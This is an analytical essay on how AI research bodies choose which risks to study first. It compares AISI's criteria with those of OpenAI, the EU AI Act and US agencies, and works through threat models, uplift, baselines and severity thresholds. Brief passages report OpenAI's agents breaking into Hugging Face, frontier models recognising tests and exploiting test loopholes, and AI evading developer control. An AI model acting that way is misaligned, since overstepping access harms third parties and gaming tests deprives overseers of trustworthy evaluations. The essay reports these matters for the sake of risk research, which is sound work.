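# Choosing which AI risks to research first: near-term enablement, serious harm, and whether a risk can be tracked and mitigated

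## The three tests, where they come from, and the decision they serve

Risk prioritisation in AI research means choosing which harms from AI a research body will study first, and which it will leave until later or to somebody else. It has to choose because its budget and staff limit how many surveys and experiments it can run in a year, and the possible harms range from teenagers growing too attached to a chatbot to trading software setting off a market crash. A team with no stated criteria still makes these choices, and they probably reflect what its staff already knew how to study.

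The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government research body set up in November 2023. Much of its work is testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, for dangerous abilities. In 2025 it added a Societal Resilience Team to study societal risks, which arise when people use AI widely and it interacts with markets and institutions. Testing one model on its own may not reveal these risks. The team monitors how frontier AI spreads through different settings and gives the UK government evidence-based assessments of the risks. It also funds outside research through a grant scheme, the Challenge Fund.

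The team's criteria appear in AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, a statement of July 2025. The team puts first the risks that current and near-term frontier AI systems enable and that could cause serious harm, and it concentrates on harms it believes it can "feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate against". That makes three tests: enablement (how far AI makes a harm possible, cheaper, larger or more likely than it would otherwise be), severity, and the feasibility of doing something useful. With them AISI picked four areas to start on:

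- Critical overreliance: the people who run energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications come to depend on AI for critical decisions, and accidents or widespread failures follow.
- Emotional dependence: users, especially young or vulnerable ones, form unhealthy attachments to AI companions and other human-like systems, and become easier to manipulate.
- Fraud and crime: criminals use AI to produce more convincing scams, faster and in greater numbers.
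- Financial system instability: AI agents make more and more interconnected decisions in financial markets, which could end in a crash or a liquidity crisis.

AISI also named risks that it was interested in monitoring but did not prioritise: AI's effects on the information ecosystem and the labour market, and its use in education, healthcare and justice. It did not explain its decision for each risk, so an outsider can't tell which test any of them failed.

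### The wording of the tests

AISI left several parts of these criteria undefined, including how long a period "near-term" covers. Its earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants paid for work on risks "beyond the capabilities of individual models", and when it launched them, AISI wrote of preparing for much greater adoption of AI over the next two to five years. Two years and five years would plausibly give different lists of near-term systems. A bank that already lets software agents trade belongs on both, while a financial system in which most trades pass between such agents may belong only on the five-year list. A team that borrows these criteria therefore has to define a near-term system as one that exists now or that it expects within a stated planning period.

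The severity test also doesn't define "serious" with a number. It requires only that a risk "could" cause serious harm, so a risk can pass without any estimate of how likely that harm is.

The test of feasibility has two halves, trackability and tractability. Trackability is whether an observer can see changes in a risk early and reliably enough to act on them. Tractability is how much the risk would fall for a given amount of extra work. AISI's plan of work divides in the same way. Three of its four steps concern tracking: mapping which sectors and user groups use frontier AI and for what, measuring who is vulnerable and how individual harms could cascade, and building data collection and risk indicators. The other step is to stress-test possible safeguards and policies to find out what works in practice, which concerns mitigation.

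A single yes or no on "feasible" can't show that a risk is easier to track than to mitigate, or the reverse. Statistical offices already publish employment figures, so a research team could follow some of AI's effects on jobs without having much power to change them. Overreliance could be easier to mitigate than to track. A grid operator can reduce the damage an AI failure would do by making its staff practise running the network by hand, even if nobody knows how to measure how dependent on AI the staff had become.

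It is also not clear whose ability to mitigate a risk counts. AISI wrote of harms that "we believe we can" deal with, which, read strictly, would exclude anything that only a bank supervisor or a chatbot company could fix. But the same statement says the team develops mitigations for a wide range of actors, including governments, regulators, researchers and communities of users. This suggests a looser reading, in which someone must be able to act on the risk, but not necessarily the team itself.

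### What changed between May and July 2025

Two months earlier, the Institute had published criteria for its whole research programme in *Our Research Agenda*. It said it weighed several factors and named three: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI capabilities make the risk particularly worse, and whether a government-backed research organisation is the best body to deliver the solutions.

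The July version leaves the severity factor mostly unchanged but drops national security, which makes sense for a team that studies companions and scams. The May version of the enablement factor emphasized the most advanced capabilities, so a harm that an ordinary, older model can already produce would score low. The July version required only that current or near-term frontier systems enable the harm. Fraud fits the July wording better, since a scammer may do very well with a model somewhat behind the best.

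The largest change concerns the solutions. In May the question was whether government is the right body to deliver them, and in July it was whether the team can track and mitigate the harm at all. These questions can give opposite answers. A problem may be feasible to work on, but if many capable people already work on it, another government team adds little. The July criteria therefore omit neglectedness, which is how little work others already do on a problem, and so how much additional work would add. AISI's July statement does mention, outside the criteria, that government can develop mitigations "that may not otherwise happen", but a reader who copies only the three tests will leave neglectedness out.

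The May agenda also shows where the four areas came from. It listed six large-scale risks as examples for the new team to model:

- widespread overreliance on AI
- instability in markets or communications when many AI agents interact
- harm to health or security from unreliable outputs
- economic disruption through the labour market
- AI embedded in critical national infrastructure
- the mass spread of AI-generated content

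By July the entries on overreliance and infrastructure seem to have merged into critical overreliance, and the entry on interacting agents had narrowed to finance. Labour and AI-generated content had moved to the monitoring list, with AI-generated content under the heading of the information ecosystem. Emotional dependence and fraud were not among the six. In May they had been the entries closest to the work of two other AISI teams, on human influence and on criminal misuse. The July list therefore looks more like a negotiated starting point than the result of applying one filter to a fixed set of candidates, as is probably true of most such lists.

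### Risk, likelihood, severity and threat models

Comparing AISI's criteria with others requires defining risk, likelihood and severity. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines "risk" as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Likelihood is that probability, and severity is how bad the harm would be, including its scale, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

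The law does not say how to combine the two. The most common way is to multiply them. If a harm has probability *p* in a given year and would cost *s*, the expected harm is *p* × *s*. If several outcomes are possible, the expected harm is the sum of their products. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wave of AI-assisted scams has a 50% chance of costing £200 million next year, and that a market crash caused by AI agents has a 1% chance of costing £10 billion. Each has an expected harm of £100 million, because the crash is fifty times as severe but one fiftieth as likely. A team that ranks by expected harm should therefore rank them equally, even though the crash would come far ahead in a ranking by severity.

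None of AISI's three tests covers likelihood directly. The enablement test covers it partly, because AI is unlikely to cause a harm soon if no current or expected system could contribute to it. Otherwise, a risk with a one in ten chance of happening can pass as easily as a risk with a one in ten thousand chance. This omission makes some sense for a research team, because the research is often meant to establish how likely a risk is. It would be a serious gap in a criterion for spending on flood defences, where engineers have a century of records from which to estimate likelihood.

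A threat model is a step-by-step account of who or what causes a harm, by what means, and against whom. AISI's criminal misuse team builds these accounts with the Home Office and law enforcement, and looks for the steps where a frontier model gives a criminal significantly more help than the internet or the dark web already does. Societal risks often don't involve a criminal. Emotional dependence, for example, may arise between a company that makes its product pleasant to talk to and the few million people who enjoy using it. A threat model for such a risk still has to name the steps so that they can be checked.

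### How other bodies choose

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the most explicit set of criteria. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its procedure for deciding which abilities of its models need close measurement and prepared safeguards. It calls these Tracked Categories, and a capability qualifies only if the risk it creates meets all five conditions:

1. Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway to a severe harm in that area, with frontier AI as the enabler.
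2. Measurable: OpenAI can construct or adopt evaluations of capabilities "that closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: a plausible threat model in the area would create severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome as described, at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
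5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI wrote that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed these criteria. In April 2025, three areas met them: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may classify capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm as Research Categories, and it develops threat models and ways to measure them.

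The European Union's AI Act defines a "systemic risk" by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) turns this definition into a procedure that developers can choose to follow to show that they comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a developer must always assess four specified risks and look for others itself. The four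 are loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The United States chose a single adjective, "demonstrable", to define which AI risks to focus on. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and would focus its national security evaluations of models on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick presented the change as relief for innovators from "censorship and regulations". The centre has since been renamed CAISSI because the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. NIST,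 the standards agency that houses the centre, has kept the sentence about demonstrable risks unchanged on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| Source | AI's part in the harm | How bad | Evidence needed | Scope for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, May 2025 | The most advanced capabilities make it particularly worse | Severe and widespread, or a threat to national security | Not stated | Government-backed research body best placed to deliver solutions |
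| AISI, July 2025 | Current or near-term frontier AI enables it | Could be serious | Team can track it | Team can mitigate it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Plausible pathway; net new since about 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Evaluations can measure the capability | Harm is immediate, or no feasible remedy exists |
| European Commission, AI Act | Specific to the most advanced general-purpose models | Significant impact on the EU market, able to spread at scale | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects | Not stated |
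| U.S. Department of Commerce, June 2025 | A capability of a commercial AI system | May threaten national security | "Demonstrable" | Not stated |

The areas chosen using these criteria overlap less than one might expect, partly because AISI's four areas are those of a single team. Other AISI teams cover cyberattacks, dangerous science and loss of control, so the inclusion of scams but not bioweapons in this team's list doesn't mean the Institute considers bioweapons unimportant.

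Some of the difference is real, though. Emotional dependence would be hard to fit to OpenAI's list, because it builds up over months and a person can often recover from it. Fraud would probably pass "net new", since the condition allows for greater scale or lower cost, but the damage would be unlikely to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. "Demonstrable" is harder to apply because the Department of Commerce did not define it. On a natural reading, it favours risks that a laboratory can show in a test. A tester can show in an afternoon that a model writes working attack code, but showing that reliance on AI has made a hospital's staff worse at their jobs would take years and a comparison group.

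### Research, regulation and release

AISI uses its list to decide what its own team works on. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the Institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Legislators and AI companies use criteria that sound much like AISI's, but it isn't safe to carry a criterion from one setting to another, because the consequences of a mistake differ too much.

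A research team that chooses the wrong risks loses a year or two of work and can then change its list. A regulator's choice imposes duties on companies that may challenge them in court, so the criteria must be specific enough to enforce and general enough to cover cases nobody has listed. A company deciding whether to hold back a model must act by a deadline on whatever evidence it has. It loses time and revenue if it holds back a safe model, but may cause irreversible harm if it releases a dangerous one.

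OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached Critical, the higher of its two danger levels for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the lower level, High, and also during development for models at Critical, whatever the plans for release. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the pause to the evidence about Astra and an incident in which its agents had broken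 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It did not conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold until 1 September, when it reported the results of further evaluations in *Path to Astra*.

So the company tightened its controls more than three weeks before it was satisfied that the threshold had been crossed. That order seems right for a decision about holding back a model. But "we can't rule it out" would not work as a criterion for choosing research topics, because a team can rule out almost nothing and would be left with its original list.

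The measurability test also transfers poorly from release decisions to research priorities. OpenAI had good reason to require a measure, because a rule that stops a release when a model's score passes a threshold needs a score. For a research body, the lack of a measure may be the best reason to start work. OpenAI concedes this in its own Research Categories, which include capabilities that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. A law meant to protect the public can hardly exempt a danger because the data are poor, so the European Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. Developers are also to take account of where current trends in adoption and research lead.

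AISI's test and OpenAI's fifth criterion conflict most clearly over harms that nobody can fix. AISI's test gives lower priority to harms the team cannot feasibly mitigate, whereas the lack of a feasible remedy is one of the two ways a harm can meet OpenAI's criterion. The terms differ somewhat, because mitigation includes prevention and OpenAI had in mind repair after the event. Each criterion still suits the decision it serves. Researchers want to work on problems where their work will help, while a company with a finished model should be most reluctant to release it when nobody could repair the harm afterwards. If the company used AISI's test to decide on release, it would give the least weight to the harms it was least able to mitigate.

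Speed of harm is a milder case of the same thing. When damage is slow and reversible, a company has some justification for releasing a model, watching what happens and correcting course. That justification depends on somebody watching, so a body like AISI has a reason to study the slow harms that OpenAI's criteria screen out.

One organisation may also need more than one list of risks. The five criteria of 2025 still describe what OpenAI chose to track, but in May 2026 the company published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covering the risks it is legally required to assess (OpenAI, 2026). The document is meant to show how OpenAI's practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and it uses "systemic" for both the catastrophic risks of the Californian law and the systemic risks of the European one. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation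 of its approach to the most serious risks.

The three kinds of decision affect one another. The UK government hoped in 2023 that the Institute's evaluations would be an early warning system and lead to better-informed decisions by governments and companies, and OpenAI allows a Research Category to become a Tracked Category once the methods are good enough. A research list therefore has more influence than its modest legal status suggests. If no research body studies a risk, that risk may never get a threat model or a measure, and it will then keep failing any test of measurability, however much harm it does.

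## Describing each risk and testing whether near-term systems enable it

A research body can apply the three tests only to risks on its list, so it needs a longer list than its staff would write from memory. The largest public source of candidates is probably the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, searched for documents that classify the risks of AI, and later added others that experts recommended. By March 2026 they had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 of these documents. To reduce the risks to a usable number of groups, they tried sorting them into an existing classification and changed its categories until the relevant risks fitted. The result was seven broad domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and 24 subdomains.

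About 13% of the 1,725 entries were not assigned to a subdomain because the original document gave too little detail or didn't describe a risk. For example, one framework listed "Governance - Regulation" without saying how regulation could cause harm.

The repository is most useful for finding gaps. The average framework covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a team that relies on a single framework will probably miss most of them. How often frameworks mention a risk is also a poor guide to its importance. Only 7% mentioned risks from interactions among AI agents, which include the financial market risk that worries AISI. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, and they left out frameworks that cover a single sector. A team interested in banks or power grids therefore has to ask people who work there about other risks to consider.

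*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from earlier researchers that a taxonomy of risks may look complete when nobody has the data to show that it is. AI companies tend to work from much shorter lists. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), they assess preset categories, such as cyberoffence and automated AI research, and lack processes for finding risks outside them.

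How a list divides up the risks also affects which ones rank highest. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the repository's 24 subdomains. "Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" both ranked among the five most severe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap, and that an AI system helping to synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. If they had merged the two, the combined risk would presumably have taken one place, and the sixth-ranked risk would have entered the top five with no change in the experts' views.

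If a team adds up expected losses instead of collecting ratings, merging risks raises their rank even more. Suppose, with invented figures, that fraud costs £300 million a year and AI failures in power grids cost £150 million. Fraud ranks first as a single risk, but if the team splits it into invoice scams (£120 million), romance scams (£100 million) and fake investments (£80 million), grid failures rank first.

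How risks are grouped can affect which one ranks first. The repository puts emotional and practical dependence on AI into one subdomain, while AISI made emotional dependence and critical overreliance two of its four areas. There is no correct number of categories, so a team can rank its list twice, once with the doubtful categories merged and once with them split, and distrust any top ranking that depends on the grouping.

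### Turning a label into a threat model

The repository's subdomain for fraud covers students who plagiarise, criminals who impersonate someone for money, and people who make humiliating sexual images. "Does AI enable fraud?" has no single answer for all of these. The question becomes answerable once a team has written a threat model with five entries: actor, system, steps, victim and harm. Here is an invented one for an invoice scam:

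- Actor: a gang of five people with little technical skill, who write poor English.
- System: a general-purpose chatbot that can search the web, and a service that clones voices.
- Steps: find out which suppliers a company pays; email the company in a supplier's name with new bank details; pass the phone call that the company makes to check; move the money before the bank freezes it.
- Victim: a company with 200 employees, and in particular the clerk who pays its invoices.
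- Harm: the loss of one payment of about £20,000.

The entry for the system should include which tools and systems the model can access, as well as how capable it is. A chatbot that only writes text and one that can place phone calls may run on the same model but belong in different threat models. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks focus on what models can do and address these deployment conditions less systematically.

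One way to find the steps is to work backwards from the harm. Engineers have long done this with fishbone diagrams, which put the event at the head of the fish and its possible causes along the bones. The method suits the invoice scam, where each step needs the one before it, but it suits a market crash less well, because trading agents react to one another and no simple chain of causes leads to the crash. Ziosi and colleagues report the same reservation about using it for competition between AI companies.

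Another way is to ask specialists how the harm is carried out. OpenAI tests its models with questions, developed with help from domain experts, on five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. AISI plans to break its models of crime into "load bearing activities", the steps that the others depend on. In the invoice scam, moving the money may well be such a step, because better emails will gain the gang very little if it can't find people willing to lend their bank accounts.

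For emotional dependence, the steps might begin with a company that tunes a companion app so that users come back more often. A lonely teenager talks to it every night, gradually stops seeing friends, and becomes distressed when the company changes the app's personality. The weak point is the claim that the app caused the teenager to withdraw, since the teenager may have stopped seeing friends before downloading it. A researcher can tell what to measure, and when, from a threat model written out like this, but not from the label "emotional dependence" alone.

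### The enablement test in four questions

With a threat model in hand, a team can test enablement by answering four questions in order:

1. What capability does each step need?
2. Do current systems have that capability?
3. Do people use it in this way?
4. What could the same actor do without frontier AI?

The order saves money, because a team can answer the early questions at a desk or in a laboratory, while the last may need an experiment with human participants. For the invoice scam, plausible answers to the first and last questions look like this:

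| Step | Capability it needs | The same step without frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who supplies the company | Searching and summarising public records | Possible, but takes a person an hour or more |
| Write as the supplier | Fluent business English, in a reply that fits the conversation | Needs a skilled writer, or the emails look wrong |
| Pass the checking call | Imitating a known voice live | Needs an impersonator, or a clerk who doesn't check |
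| Move the money | Access to other people's bank accounts | Much the same with or without AI |

It is harder than it seems to establish whether current systems have a capability. AISI put together a set of requests for help with crimes, ran them on a variety of models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. AISI acknowledges that the tests used only text and a single exchange, and that they measured only compliance. They therefore don't show whether a model gives useful help, since a long answer to a fraudster may contain only what fraudsters already know.

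A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. If a model imitates a voice well enough to fool a clerk, it clearly has that ability. But when a model fails, the testers may have given it worse tools or fewer attempts than a criminal would, a problem that Ziosi and colleagues found in many evaluations. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the test. A team should therefore record a negative result with its date and the testers' tools, and expect to repeat the test.

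Evidence of use comes from several sources. AISI intends to work with AI developers and the police to analyse records of criminal prompts. For societal risks, it plans to use interviews, case studies and field observation as well as statistics. Public databases of AI incidents also help, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that many rely on voluntary reports, so they may reflect what attracted publicity more than what is common or serious. Successful frauds are especially likely to be missing, since victims often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote the email they received.

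For a research body, a risk should not fail the test just because nobody yet misuses a capability that already exists, at least when the actor has an obvious motive. The period before misuse begins may be the only time when research can still help. But the team should record that it has found a capability and no use, because that is a much weaker finding than many cases in police records.

### Counterfactual uplift

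The last of the four questions is about counterfactual uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with an AI system than they would have without it. AISI plans to measure this by giving people long crime-related tasks. Some people will have a model and others will have only internet search, and experts will write the marking scheme.

Suppose the gang has £20,000 a year to spend on its invoice scam, and a chatbot cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth and doubles the success rate by writing better emails.

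| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | £40 | £4 |
| Attempts in a year | 500 | 5,000 |
| Success rate | 1 in 400 | 1 in 200 |
| Successful attempts in a year | 1.25 | 25 |
| Money stolen, at £20,000 each | £25,000 | £500,000 |

The uplift is twentyfold, from £25,000 to £500,000. Most of it comes from the lower cost. A laboratory study that compared only how convincing the emails were would have found a twofold uplift.

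The cost of each success falls from £16,000 to £800. At £16,000 the scam barely pays, so the lower cost will draw in some gangs that would otherwise have given up, and total harm will rise by more than one would estimate from a single gang's figures. Other effects could limit the harm. If the gang's borrowed bank accounts can take only ten stolen payments a year, it steals £200,000, and the uplift drops to a factor of eight. Companies may also start ringing suppliers on a number they already hold, which would lower the success rate in both columns.

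*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in a risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A large relative increase can even add less harm than a small one. If a rare scam costs the country £1 million a year and AI makes it twenty times as common, the extra loss is £19 million a year. If AI adds 5% to a type of fraud that costs £1 billion a year, the extra loss is £50 million a year.

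### Which baseline to use

"Without AI" could mean several things, and the answer to the enablement test can depend on which one a team picks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of comparison as marginal risk, the difference in risk from a baseline, as opposed to absolute risk, the total. It lists four baselines that AI developers could use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

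OpenAI fixed its baseline at an earlier date. It gives the tools of 2021 as an example for its "net new" criterion, and its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons applies to a model that gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited use of those tools. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI uses a different date and compares models with its researchers' output in 2024. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the tools people already have.

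A baseline that moves with the technology can hide a large rise in risk. Suppose each new model increases losses from invoice scams by 20% over the model before it, and a developer treats any increase under 25% as insignificant. Every model passes, but after ten releases losses are more than six times their original level. With a fixed baseline, the developer would have noticed the rise at the second release, when losses were 44% above that level. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that developers are inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use. It recommends that they say whether their baseline includes modern AI.

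Comparing risk with competitors' models can also allow a company to relax its safeguards. Williams and colleagues counted at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly that it is relaxing them, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

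This argument has some merit, because restricting one model does little good when people can use a similar model without restrictions. But it works only if the total risk doesn't grow with the number of people using unsafe models, and if two models can't do more damage together than either could alone. The first condition will usually fail for societal risks. If one companion app makes 1% of its users dependent, a second app with the same effect on a million new users makes another 10,000 people dependent, even if its technology is ordinary by then.

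A fixed baseline from before modern AI seems the better default for choosing research topics. The enablement test is about how much frontier AI as a whole has added to a harm, while a moving baseline measures how much the latest model added. The latest model's contribution matters for release decisions, and somewhat for research too. If an older model that anyone can download already accounts for the whole uplift, safeguards on new models won't help, and the research should focus on banks and payment systems instead. So it is worth reporting the latest model's contribution alongside the total.

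A fixed baseline gets harder to use every year. Researchers in 2026 can't give volunteers the internet of 2021, because search engines now answer many questions with text written by AI. A control group that has "only the internet" therefore gets some help from AI, and the study will understate the uplift. Other things also change over a long gap. Faster bank transfers, for example, may have increased fraud on their own. A team that expects to study a risk later would do well to measure how people perform without AI now, while they can still do the task that way.

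### Setting the planning period

So far the test has covered systems that exist. AISI's criteria also cover "near-term" systems, and that word has caused trouble for years. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that researchers who called an issue near-term or long-term were mixing up four different things:

- Capabilities: whether the issue concerns today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
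- Impacts: whether the effects on society come immediately or much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether people understand the issue fairly well or are speculating.
- Extremity: whether to consider effects of every size or give priority to very large ones.

All four are matters of degree, and they can vary separately. For example, an AI system in use today may slowly change what people expect to keep private, which is a long-term impact of a current capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such cases because they belong to neither camp. They also describe a dispute in which one side failed to keep the four separate. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that superhuman AI could threaten human existence. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts didn't expect such AI soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend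 on it coming soon.

In AISI's wording, "near-term" describes the systems, so it limits only their capabilities. A harm that takes twenty years to develop can pass this test if a current system starts it. A separate test, for extremity, covers severity. Certainty is the easiest factor to include by mistake when judging whether a risk is near-term, because an issue that researchers understand well feels closer than one they don't.

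A reasonable minimum for the planning period is the time research takes to make a difference. If a study needs six months to design and a year to run, and a regulator needs another year to consult and act, the work takes two and a half years to reduce any harm. A team that plans only one year ahead would keep missing risks that arrive before its findings can be used. The maximum depends on how far ahead anyone can forecast well enough to tell one risk from another, and that limit has become uncomfortably short.

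In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Less than seventeen months later, it concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's definition of that threshold includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A team planning one year ahead in April 2025 could have left such attacks off its list in good faith, but a team planning two years ahead would at least have had to estimate their probability.

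Forecasts have changed about as fast, and in both directions. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. About three months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

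The group also checked its old scenario against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had been extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, because nobody knew what task length would amount to full automation.

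METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this on 10 November that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been below 4%. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

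METR's estimate is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues say their quick analysis may contain errors. But in December 2025 they had revised their estimate of this same acceleration downward. If AI is speeding up AI research, forecasts that extend last year's trends will probably give dates that are too late, even for quite different risks such as voice cloning or autonomous trading.

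Societal risks often depend on people using an AI capability, and they may not use it just because it exists. An AI system might be able to do an accountant's whole job in 2027, but most companies could take years to let it. A forecast about capabilities alone can therefore make a risk look closer than it is. Forecasts should give separate dates for when AI systems will have a capability and when people will use it.

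For these reasons, it is better to give each risk on the working list a date and a probability than to call it "near-term". An entry, with invented numbers, might read: "By 31 December 2028 there is a 90% chance that agents built on general-purpose models can trade without human approval for each order, and a 30% chance that they place a quarter of the orders on the London Stock Exchange." Readers can dispute these forecasts now and check them against what happened in January 2029. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers only to be specific about what they meant by "near-term", which may have been enough in 2020.

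The team then needs a minimum probability for keeping a risk on the list. "More likely than not" is probably too high. Kokotajlo's forecast probability of the automated AI researcher arriving by the end of 2027 was below 50% in August and above it in November. A team planning to the end of 2027 with that threshold would have left the risks that follow from this milestone off the list until there was a year left to study them. A minimum of about 10% would use more staff time on risks that never materialise, but the team would lose less research time when a forecast moves by a year or more in three months.

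## Rating how serious the harm could be

Once a team has judged that near-term AI could enable a harm, it has to decide whether the harm would be serious. AISI gave no number for "serious", but other bodies have published numbers ranging from about fifty victims to several thousand.

### Three published thresholds

OpenAI has the highest bar of the three for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says the bar is high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures cover many smaller harms. A risk below this bar may still be serious by ordinary standards.

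California's SB 53, a law on companies that develop frontier models, sets a far lower threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of a few listed things. The law firm Goodwin summarises them in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) as aiding the creation or release of weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. A team that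 adopts a figure like 50 or 100 is relying on a legislature's judgement, because no measurement produces such a figure.

The UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies to plan for, uses a scale rather than a single threshold. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), government departments describe each risk as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They rate its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. A "moderate" rating, the middle of the scale, can mean up to 200 deaths, 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register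 with Cyber Warnings*.

A team that uses this method has to decide for itself what counts as "highly unlikely". In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), that phrase is the official label for a probability of 5–25%, but the register includes scenarios with a probability below 0.2%, so the officials who exclude "highly unlikely" variations evidently mean something else by it. A team could, for example, ignore any version of a harm with less than a one in a thousand chance of happening in the planning period.

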